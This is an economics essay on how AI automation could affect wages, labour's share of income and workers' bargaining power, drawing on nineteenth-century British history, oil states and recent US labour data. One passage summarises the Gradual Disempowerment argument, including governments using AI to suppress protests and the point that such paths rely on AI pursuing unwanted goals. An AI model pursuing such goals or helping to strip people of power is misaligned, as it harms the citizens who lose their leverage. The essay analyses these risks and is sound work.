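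Caselli and Manning differ from Korinek and Suh mainly on the return on capital. Caselli and Manning hold the interest rate constant in the long run and see no clear reason why new technology should raise it, but full automation is such a reason. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the return on capital before wear and tear rises from about 16 per cent a year to 50 and stays there, because there is always work that an extra machine can do without people. Workers are left with less even though output is growing fast.

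Caselli and Manning set aside the case of robots identical to people, because labour would then no longer be the one input that nobody can produce more of. In their long-run comparison, wages would fall to zero, but so would all prices, and they say that a different model is needed to describe how an economy could get there. Their argument is a good guide to the effects of AI while labour remains scarce, but it does not rule out a collapse in wages once labour is no longer scarce.

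### How much depends on the last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect that point to be a long way off. They call essential tasks "weak links", because having far more of one does little good while the others stay scarce. If machines took over tasks that account for a fraction *s* of GDP and did them infinitely well, GDP would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

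where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. For software, about 2 per cent of GDP, the gain is less than 1 per cent. For all mental work, which they put at a third of GDP, it is 19 per cent (they give 18).

Pay would change much more than output. The tasks that machines had not taken over would slow growth, but they would not protect the pay of people whose work had been automated. On the same assumptions, all income would go to those remaining tasks. People who did mental work would earn nothing unless they could change jobs, while other workers would earn nearly 80 per cent more. Total pay would fall by about a tenth.

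Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If automation continues at its historical pace, GDP per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its earlier trend. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent a year in 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. If machines can do every task, simulated income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means the model stops applying.

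Their measure of past automation is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines were doing in each year. If the true rate of automation was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Growth could also be faster than in the fast simulation, which extrapolates from an industry in which people did nearly all the research. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts that automation will come sooner and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

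The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome for workers depends on whether some tasks are never automated. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income goes to 100 per cent. If people always do 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share goes to zero, because machines make all the other tasks almost free. If the human fraction keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share can settle at around 37 per cent. At the historical pace of automation, these three scenarios look the same for the next 75 years.

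People seem likely to keep doing some tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Restrepo's definition of AGI requires that compute be able to replace athletes, but Thompson and colleagues object that it hardly could.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world and was always available. His argument is plausible for much of medicine and therapy, where people mainly want to get better, but it doesn't work for sport.

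However, the last human tasks can earn labour most of national income only if the economy cannot grow without more of them. Jones and Tonetti assume this of every task. Energy, food and science might meet that condition, but machines will probably learn to do this work eventually. Sport and live performance may always be done by humans, but an economy can grow a thousandfold without a similar increase in football matches. If most of the remaining human work is of that kind, some people will still have well-paid jobs, but labour's share of income will become very small.

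## Unions, votes and bargaining power

Most models of full automation assume that workers earn exactly what they add to output. Some historians and economists doubt that early industrial employers set pay this way. They argue that British workers gained little because they could not vote or legally bargain together, and that pay rose once they had won both rights. If so, people might secure a share of the gains from AI by organising, provided they still had the power to make demands.

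### Pay as the result of a bargain

The institutional explanation makes four claims:

1. Firms earned a surplus, more than they needed to stay in business, and could have paid higher wages out of it.
2. Workers lacked the legal and political power to claim part of it.
3. Reforms gave them that power.
4. Pay rose as a result.

Suppose a worker could earn *o* in another job, and *v* is the most a firm would pay rather than lose that worker. Any wage between the two leaves both sides better off than parting. If workers get a fraction β of the difference,

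$$w = o + \beta\,(v - o)$$

where β measures their bargaining power. A weaver who is worth £80 a year to a mill and could earn £50 elsewhere gets £53 if β is 0.1 and £65 if it is 0.5. When many mills compete for the same weavers, rival offers push *o* up to nearly £80 and bargaining power hardly matters.

Some evidence suggests that nineteenth-century firms had a surplus to bargain over. Naidu and Yuchtman (2016), in *Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History*, found that when the price of an American firm's product rose, its employees earned significantly more than very similar workers elsewhere. That should not happen with perfect competition for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that Lancashire mill owners agreed not to hire people who had quit another mill in the area, which would have kept *o* low. But the cotton industry was very competitive. New mills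 could open until unusual profits disappeared, so the average mill may have had little surplus to share.

Acemoglu and Johnson think workers gain from technology only if it makes them more valuable to employers and they have the power to claim part of that value. Before 1832, fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote, and Parliament's main concern was to protect property. Laws against "combining" prevented workers from bargaining as a group, though the authorities did not enforce them against employers. Industrialisation then gave political influence to factory owners, whose interests clashed with workers' more directly than landowners' interests had.

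They date the improvement from about 1850, when new tasks, wider voting rights and stronger unions all began to help. This overlap makes their account hard to test, because new tasks might have raised pay without any change in workers' power.

### Thompson on factory power

Acemoglu and Johnson take much of their account of power from E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Thompson thought workers had lost much that wages did not measure. In a weaver's cottage, young children wound the bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and adolescents worked a second or third loom. The family could talk or sing as they worked and eat together when they chose. In a factory, the employer decided when people worked, how fast and under what discipline. Thompson wrote that entering a factory meant falling from being "a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or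 a 'hand'".

The pay gap between factory workers and handloom weavers gives a rough idea of what this independence might have been worth. In 1820 factory workers earned 25 pence a week more, a quarter of a weaver's pay. A weaver who turned down a factory job must have valued his independence at that much or more. But this applies only to weavers who had the choice, and many didn't, because factories preferred to hire women and children.

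If factory work was that unpleasant, part of the later rise in average pay only compensated people for doing it. Towns were also unhealthy. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, while sewers and clean water lagged far behind. Real wage figures account for the cost of food and rent, but not for disease or harsh working conditions.

### Did the reforms come before the rise in pay?

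| Year | Reform | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Repeal of the Combination Acts | Unions were no longer illegal, though an Act of 1825 restricted strikes again |
| 1832 | First Reform Act | Gave the vote to middle-class householders; about a fifth of men could now vote |
| 1847 | Ten Hours Act | Limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act | Gave the vote to many working men in towns; about a third of men could now vote |
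| 1871 | Trade Union Act | Made unions clearly legal, though another Act that year made much of what strikers did a crime |
| 1875 | Employers and Workmen Act, and Conspiracy and Protection of Property Act | Ended criminal penalties for leaving a job early, and relaxed the law on strikes |
| 1884 | Third Reform Act | Gave the vote to many working men in the countryside; about 60 per cent of men could now vote |

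Most of these reforms came too late to have started the rise in wages. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say it is widely agreed that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Hardly any workers could vote then, and the law on strikes was unclear and often harsh.

The repeal of the Combination Acts is the only pro-worker reform in the table that came early enough. It may have helped, but an 1823 law allowed workers to be sentenced to hard labour for leaving their jobs, so it is hard to say whether workers had more power in 1825 than in 1822.

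The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar point about the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote. It says they gained ground only in the 1840s, when wages were already growing, and credits them with securing the vote. But Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and most working men did not get the vote until 1867 or 1884. So the vote came well after wages began to grow, which further weakens the institutional explanation.

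The article blames politicians, rather than employers or machines, for workers' hardship, because war and tariffs on grain made food expensive. The lack of a vote could also have hurt workers in this way, because a Parliament of landowners imposed the tariffs through the Corn Laws. But repealing these laws probably raised real wages by no more than a few per cent, so they can't explain much of the pause either.

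The timing fits better after 1860. In Allen's figures, wages then grew faster than output per worker, and labour's share of income recovered. Greater bargaining power could explain some of that recovery, along with cheap grain and investment.

Crafts estimates that labour's share of income was already higher in 1860 than in 1800, although most working men still had no vote. By his figures, workers had little lost share to recover. His estimates end in 1860, so they do not show whether unions and votes raised the share further.

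Bargaining could not have caused most of the rise in pay on either set of figures. If workers in 1840 had won a fifth of all profits, their pay would have risen by about 10 per cent using Crafts's income shares and 16 per cent using Allen's. This is a substantial but one-time gain. Pay could keep rising for decades only if output per worker did too.

Wage figures miss some of what the reforms achieved. If a mill worker's day fell from twelve hours to ten and her weekly pay stayed the same, she would earn a fifth more per hour, but a series of weekly earnings would show no change. Wage figures also miss the benefit of laws that kept young children out of factories.

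### What changes in the law did to wages

Until 1875, a British manual worker who left a job before the contract ended was committing a crime. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, the penalty was up to three months' hard labour. A reform of 1867 mostly replaced prison with fines, but workers who couldn't pay or refused to go back to work could still be jailed. Employers who broke a contract faced only a civil claim.

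*Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2011) provides the best evidence on how this law affected pay. Employers brought more than 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875, more than for petty theft. Most were against workers who had left before their contracts ended, and employers usually won. Prosecutions increased when the textile, iron and coal industries were booming and workers could have got better pay elsewhere.

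If the law held wages down, its repeal in 1875 should have raised them most in the counties where employers had used it most. Naidu and Yuchtman compared wages across English and Welsh counties from 1851 to 1905 and found this pattern. A county with one standard deviation more prosecutions before 1875 had wages 1 to 1.5 per cent higher afterwards, relative to other counties.

When they allowed for the previous year's wage, the effect was only 0.2 to 0.35 per cent. But those smaller numbers measure the effect in a single year. In these versions about 85 per cent of any change in wages carries over into the next year, so the effect builds up:

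$$\frac{0.2}{1-0.86} \approx 1.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.35}{1-0.85} \approx 2.3$$

The long-run effect is therefore between about 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, much like the first estimate. This may partly reflect other changes in the same counties around 1875, especially since unions were growing quickly. Naidu and Yuchtman control for membership of one large union, the engineers' union, but that is an imperfect measure of union strength.

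They also don't regard the higher pay as a pure gain, because wages became less steady after 1875. In their model, employers had kept workers on through slumps in return for lower wages, and the threat of prosecution had stopped workers from leaving in booms. Some workers wanted this security. In 1844, when coal owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one, the miners asked for a six-month one.

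Unions probably raised their members' pay, but had only a small effect on the average worker's. The economic historians Timothy Hatton, George Boyer and Roy Bailey estimated that British union members around 1890 earned 15 to 20 per cent more than similar non-members. Roughly one worker in eight belonged to a union by 1900, so this premium would have raised average pay by only about 2 per cent. Unions may also have affected non-members' pay. Employers might have paid them more to keep unions out, or less if people shut out of union jobs crowded into other work.

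Most researchers who study voting rights ask why elites extended the vote, not how doing so affected wages. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The riots alarmed voters, although the rioters themselves could not vote. The Reform Act of 1832 still did not give farm labourers the vote.

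Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites widened the franchise to avoid revolution. Elites could have promised to spend more on the poor instead, but nobody would have trusted them to keep that promise once the unrest ended. Giving people the vote made the promise harder to break. The threat of revolt was probably not the only reason, since the parties were also competing for new supporters by 1867.

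Votes did lead to better labour law. Before the election of 1874, the Trades Union Congress campaigned against criminal penalties for leaving a job and threatened to support its own candidates. Many urban workers could vote by then, so candidates from both main parties promised repeal. The Conservatives won and repealed the penalties the next year, although many of their supporters were employers who opposed repeal.

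Workers gained power, and it improved their hours, their legal rights and, to some extent, their pay. There is little evidence that it ended the wage pause. Rising demand for labour may also have been part of the reason workers gained power, because it is easier to organise when employers are short of workers. The Durham Miners' Association grew from 1,899 members in 1870 to 38,000 in 1875, during a coal boom.

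### Which kinds of leverage would survive AI?

Bargaining can't raise pay above the cost of replacing the worker. Suppose AI could do the weaver's £80 job for £55. The mill would then pay at most £55 to keep him, so with a β of 0.5 his wage would fall from £65 to £52.50. Even a union strong enough to win the whole surplus could get him only £55. If AI could do the job for less than the £50 he could earn elsewhere, there would be no surplus to bargain over.

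Nineteenth-century reforms raised β, and they raised *o* by making it safer to quit. AI threatens to lower *v*, and it might lower *o* too if it can also do the jobs that people would move to.

Workers had other kinds of leverage besides strikes, and some depend less on being hard to replace.

| Source of leverage | Why it worked | Does it require people to be hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers lost output | Yes, in the jobs on strike |
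| Taxes | Governments needed money from people's work and spending | Yes, unless people have other income to tax |
| Military service | Governments needed people willing to fight | Yes, in the armed forces |
| Threat of revolt | Soldiers and police might refuse to stop it | Yes, in the army and police, but not in other jobs |
| Votes | Politicians needed a majority | No, as long as governments respect elections |

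AI may make strikes more powerful before it makes them useless. If 100 workers stop a factory that makes £10,000 worth of goods a day, each striker costs the owner £100 a day. If AI then takes over all but ten of the jobs and the factory still can't run without those ten workers, each of them costs the owner £1,000 a day by striking. But this extra power helps only the few who remain, and it gives the owner a strong reason to automate their jobs too.

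AI can also weaken workers without replacing anyone. An employer who can't see how hard people work may pay them more than they could get elsewhere, so that they fear losing the job. If software can monitor workers all day, the employer no longer needs to pay extra. Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI surveillance to shift power towards managers in this way.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose every kind of leverage in the table, including votes. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Nobody knows how well voting would work without that need, because every government so far has depended on its citizens.

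In their account, people can lose power without anyone planning to seize it. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors. Governments then collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies, which use their growing wealth to influence policy. Rivalry with other countries also pushes governments to automate their armies and administrations. Elections may continue, but governments can ignore the results more easily because they no longer depend on people's cooperation and can use AI to prevent protests.

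British history supports only part of this argument. Working men won the vote in 1867 and 1884, when Britain had no conscription, and almost none of them earned enough to pay income tax, although they paid duties on beer, tea and tobacco. Strikes, unrest and competition between parties probably mattered more. Military service became important later, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918 after conscripting millions.

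*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paths to disempowerment still rely on AI being misaligned, or pursuing goals people don't want. This is some comfort to those who control AI systems, but a system that perfectly obeys its owner would not protect people who own none.

Another reply is that people don't need a job to vote. Retired people don't work, yet democracies pay them large pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that if governments kept control of AI, or if no group became strong enough to overthrow them, normal democratic rules would still apply. Voters who now oppose wealth taxes might then support taxing very rich people who no longer contribute anything.

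This is the strongest reason for optimism, at least for the first years of widespread automation. Pensioners are an imperfect precedent, though, since working people support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. No large group of voters has yet had to live permanently on income that a small group of owners would rather keep.

### The comparison with oil states

Countries that depend on oil income offer some evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because most of their income is rent from a natural resource. Their rulers therefore gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI to have similar incentives.

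Oil states have treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two oil-rich autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s and later received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent money on their people because they feared revolt.

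Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat. The government saves the revenue in a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and other established democracies have also tended to stay democratic after finding it. The countries with the largest AI companies include the United States, a long-established democracy, and China, which is not a democracy.

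Norway has never been as dependent on oil as a fully automated country would be on AI. Oil provides about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, so taxpayers pay for most of the state. Its hospitals, offices and army also need people. AI could replace many of those people, and unlike oil it won't run out, so a government would have less reason to develop other sources of income. Norway shows that a democracy can share a large windfall, but not that democracy would survive if people's work brought in almost nothing.

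Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* considers its survival uncertain, because such extreme inequality would conflict with the egalitarian ideals behind democratic government.

Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could itself weaken citizens. Working people pay taxes, and the government has to keep them productive and cooperative. If they lived on government payments instead, the government could threaten to stop paying. This danger is real, and it is a reason to make the payments hard to withdraw. Refusing to redistribute would leave people with neither wages nor payments.

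### Restoring wages or sharing capital income

Governments could try to keep wages high, or let them lag and give people part of what AI earns. British unions and labour law took the first approach, which would be much harder if AI could do all work. In the earlier example of 100 planners and builders, AGI holds pay at 0.8 units of output, the price of the four units of compute that could replace each worker. If a union demanded 1.3 units, firms would use compute instead. A law reserving some jobs for people could raise their pay, but it would reduce output.

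Sharing the income from compute has no such limit. For example, the government could tax a fifth of what compute earns, or own a fifth of the compute, and divide the resulting income equally.

| Compute | Wage | Payment per person | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The wage is the same in both rows, while the payment grows with the stock of compute. The tax doesn't raise wages, because firms still pay 0.2 for a unit of compute and the owners keep less of it. The tax could discourage investment, but even if it reduced the larger stock by a quarter, to 7,500, each person would receive 3.0, nearly four times the wage.

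Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. Cloud computing companies would check the number of tokens, estimate it from typical use if that failed, and inspect the AI system itself as a last resort.

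Taxing AI where people use it has the advantage of sending the revenue to those countries. British workers could vote to tax the mills because the mills were in Britain, but votes are a weak way of sharing income across borders. Workers in Kenya, for example, can't vote to tax American data centres. A tax on computations would be easiest to collect where the chips are, so most of the revenue would go to countries that are already rich.

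However, to avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI services sold to final consumers. A company that replaced its accounts department with AI would pay no token tax on it. Irwin and colleagues also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. With business use exempt, the token tax could raise money but would do little to affect whether companies choose machines or workers. People could also avoid it by running AI models on their own computers, a problem the paper leaves for further research.

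Restrepo suggests either having the owners of compute pay for a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, when its state fund began paying residents a yearly dividend. Public ownership would give people a direct claim on AI's earnings, but governments would have to buy the compute or take it from its owners, and would bear the loss when chips became obsolete. They would also profit from the same automation they were responsible for regulating.

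Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about the franchise applies to all these proposals. A promise to share the income from AI is unreliable if governments or companies can drop it once they no longer need people's work. A government can easily cut a yearly payment in its next budget. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back, though a government that no longer feared voters or strikes could still confiscate them. People are therefore more likely to get a lasting arrangement if they demand it while employers and governments still depend on them.

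## Have output and pay separated elsewhere, and is AI separating them now?

Industrialisation did not hold back pay everywhere. The early United States, Japan and China each took a different course from Britain, although their records have problems of their own.

In *Wages and Labor Markets in the United States, 1820–1860* (2000), the economic historian Robert Margo used the payrolls of army posts that hired civilians and found that wages adjusted for consumer prices rose over the period, with setbacks. Farmland was plentiful, so population growth pushed down wages less in America than in Britain. Nobody has a good measure of labour's share of income before 1860, so it is unclear whether pay kept up with output. Higher wages did not bring better health, since men born in the 1850s grew up shorter than men born around 1830.

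Japan's record is closer to Allen's account of Britain. Ryoshin Minami and Akira Ono found that labour's share of income outside farming fell gradually in the decades before the Second World War. Minami thought the country had surplus farm labour until about 1960, so Lewis's model fits Japan better than it fits Britain.

In China, labour's share fell by more than ten percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2007 in the official figures, then partly recovered. Chong-En Bai and Zhenjie Qian showed in *The Factor Income Distribution in China* (2010) that part of this fall came from an accounting change in 2004, when statisticians began to count the earnings of the self-employed as profit. Much of the rest came from the decline of farming, where statisticians count nearly all income as pay. If labour gets 90 per cent of income in farming and 45 per cent elsewhere, and farming shrinks from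 20 to 10 per cent of the economy, roughly as it did in China, labour's share drops from 54 to 49.5 per cent without any change within either sector.

Real urban wages more than doubled in the same years, so Chinese workers grew much richer while their share of income fell. The share recovered as employers began to run short of young migrants from the countryside. A recovery of this kind depends on labour becoming scarce, which AI might prevent.

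### American pay and productivity since 1973

The blog Conversable Economist compares Engels' pause with the United States in recent decades, when technology advanced, profits soared and typical pay stagnated. The size of the American gap depends heavily on whose pay one counts. *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), by Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, gives these figures for 1973 to 2014.

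| Measure | Growth, 1973–2014 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, after depreciation | 72.2% |
| Average hourly compensation, at consumer prices | 42.5% |
| Median hourly compensation, at consumer prices | 8.7% |

The median worker is the one in the middle, with half of all workers earning more and half less. The headline gap is the distance from the first row to the last. Most of it lies between the average and the median:

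$$\frac{\ln(1.425/1.087)}{\ln(1.722/1.087)} \approx 59 \text{ per cent.}$$

Well over half of the gap opened because high earners' pay grew faster than other employees' pay, which by itself doesn't change labour's share of income. About three-tenths came from consumer prices rising faster than the prices of what Americans produced, and only about a tenth came from a fall in labour's share.

The gap between productivity and the average worker's pay nearly closes when pay is adjusted for inflation with the same price index as output. Martin Feldstein made this adjustment in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) and found that from 1970 to 2006 average compensation grew by 1.7 per cent a year and output per hour by 1.9 per cent. Feldstein was right that employers on the whole raised pay as productivity rose. But the typical family's living standards did not necessarily rise with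 output, because families buy consumer goods rather than everything the economy produces, and most of them earn less than the average.

The choice of consumer price measure also affects measured real pay. The personal consumption expenditures index, which the Federal Reserve prefers, has risen more slowly than the better-known consumer price index. Using an index that rises 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly adds about 13 per cent to measured real pay over 41 years.

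Measuring pay by wages instead of total compensation makes the gap between output and pay look larger, because health insurance, pensions and other benefits have grown as a share of pay. If a worker's hourly wage rises from $20 to $22 in real terms and benefits rise from $3 to $6, the wage is up 10 per cent and compensation 22 per cent. Compensation is the right measure for labour's share, since employers bear the whole cost. It is a less reliable guide to living standards, because some of the growth in benefits went to cover the rising cost of medical care.

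### Does faster productivity growth still raise pay?

A gap between the levels of productivity and pay doesn't show that pay has stopped responding to productivity, because something else could have pulled pay down while productivity kept pushing it up. In *Productivity and Pay* (2017), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested whether American pay grew faster when productivity did. They used growth rates from 1973 to 2016, smoothed over three years, and controlled for unemployment.

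An extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 extra points of growth in both average and median compensation, and with 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and non-supervisory workers, who make up most of the private workforce. On these estimates, if productivity grew by 2 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent for a decade, median pay would end up roughly 7 to 10 per cent higher.

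Stansbury and Summers also used the timing to test whether technology had caused the gap. If new machines both raised productivity and held down typical pay, the gap should have widened fastest when productivity was growing fastest. They found little sign of that. But the test is weaker than it looks, because automation that saves firms little money hardly raises productivity, so it could have widened the gap even when productivity was growing slowly.

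The main result is encouraging if AI resembles past technology. It is weaker evidence about AI that does whole jobs, because producing more still required people throughout those 43 years.

### Why labour's share fell in America

Autor and Kausik report that the American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019 on one official measure. Economists have proposed several causes, each with a different kind of evidence.

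Acemoglu and Restrepo point to automation, since labour's share of income fell within industries where machines took over tasks. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), instead found that the share fell most in industries where competition from imports increased most. They also estimated that about a third of the decline in the official figure came from how statisticians guess the labour income of the self-employed.

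Simcha Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, attributed labour's falling share of income to market power. He used interest rates and equipment prices to estimate what firms needed to pay for their capital, and found that this had also fallen as a share of income. Pure profit, which is what remains after paying for labour and capital, had grown. If machines had simply taken labour's place, capital's share should have risen. But because pure profit is a residual, part of it may be a return on software, brands and know-how that the accounts measure badly.

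In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor and others found that the typical firm's labour share had changed little, while sales had moved towards large firms that spend a small part of their revenue on pay. Such firms may be abusing a dominant position or may just be more efficient.

The share of employees in unions fell over the same period, from about a quarter in 1973 to about a tenth now. Weaker unions could explain lower pay for the same work, but unions shrank partly because heavily unionised factories automated or closed.

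Comparisons with other rich countries count against a purely technological explanation. In the eleven other countries that Autor and Kausik studied, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, by an average of 0.06 per cent a year. Those countries had the same computers and also bought Chinese goods, so something about American markets or institutions must have mattered as well. The same AI systems could therefore lower labour's share much more in one country than in another.

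### The official figures for 2026

Labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP. The table shows percentage changes from a year earlier. Real compensation is pay and benefits adjusted for consumer prices, and unit labour costs are pay and benefits per unit of output, not adjusted for inflation.

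| | Output per hour | Real hourly compensation | Unit labour costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Over the three full years, output per hour rose by 7.7 per cent and real compensation by 3.7 per cent, so American pay is rising, but only about half as fast as output per hour.

Some of that difference may come from price indices, as in the British data. Labour's share equals unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it falls only when businesses' prices rise faster than those costs. From 2022 to 2025 unit labour costs rose by 6.2 per cent, while the official figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent. If businesses' own prices also rose by 10 per cent, labour's share fell by about two percentage points, but if they rose by only 6.2 per cent, it didn't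 fall at all. In the latest year labour's share fell to a record low, so businesses must have raised prices by more than the 2.4 per cent rise in unit labour costs, and part of the gap is a real loss of share.

None of this shows that AI is the cause. The share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, and would have kept reaching record lows if that trend had continued. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. If AI were already changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, the effect would be hard to miss in that figure.

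Figures for single quarters deserve little weight because they can be revised. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that real hourly compensation had fallen at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the second quarter, and by November it had revised this to 1.9 per cent. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a labour share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter, but the Bureau has since revised its data back to 2021, so subtracting 53.0 from 54.1 would mix a real change with a revision.

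### Young workers in exposed jobs

National averages could easily hide an effect on a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for one in records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age. In their August 2026 revision, they find no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. That gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and there was no such gap for experienced workers.

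The 19 per cent figure compares young workers' employment in two groups of occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 per cent. The figure does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people are out of work. If each group of occupations had started with 100 young workers, and ten had then taken jobs in the second group instead of the first, the gap would be 18 per cent even though just as many young people had jobs.

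The details fit automation fairly well. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses came in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work. Young people also lost ground in jobs that rely on textbooks and written procedures, and experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

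Critics have suggested that higher interest rates, which make firms cautious about hiring, explain the pattern better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accept that rates affect total employment, but not that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the study leaves out technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic.

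Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several other objections that are harder to dismiss. Some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimated effects are still in the same direction but depend more on the details of the method.

Accounting for education also shrinks the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may have been struggling for reasons other than AI, such as outnumbering the jobs employers needed to fill. But if AI is the reason they are struggling, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. Payroll records can't show which explanation is correct.

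Studies using other data disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis, with data to 2024, in which sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs. It also cites Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though part of that decline may predate the release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, compared Danish workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, and found almost no difference in earnings or hours. Its data end in 2024, when AI could do much less on its own than it can now.

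AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, by less than 19 per cent. Even a 19 per cent fall would barely affect labour's share. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 4 per cent of employment and earn two-thirds of average pay, losing 19 per cent of those jobs would cut total pay by 0.5 per cent and labour's share from 53.0 to about 52.7 per cent. This assumes that nobody who lost a job found another and that output did not fall.

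### Is AI lowering pay or only hiring?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no change in base pay, but *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, does find lower earnings. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, the initial employment rate fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went to work in lower-paying sectors. Both results can be true, because a firm that still hires junior programmers may pay them as before, while a graduate who can't get such a job takes a worse-paid one elsewhere. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues measures what a job pays, while the Census study measures what graduates earn in whatever job they take. Handloom weavers stayed in their trade, so the job's pay and the worker's earnings were the same.

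Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report lower pay and no effect on employment, the opposite of the Stanford result. They work for Apollo, an investment firm. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI by what people use Anthropic's Claude for. In highly exposed occupations they find a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary, so the estimate seems to describe the level of pay rather than its growth rate.

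In the same study, pay fell by 24.3 per cent for exposed service workers and did not fall significantly for top earners. A loss that large within about two years is hard to believe for jobs in which AI does little of the physical work. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and the end of those raises may explain some of the fall that the study attributes to AI.

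### Missing white-collar jobs

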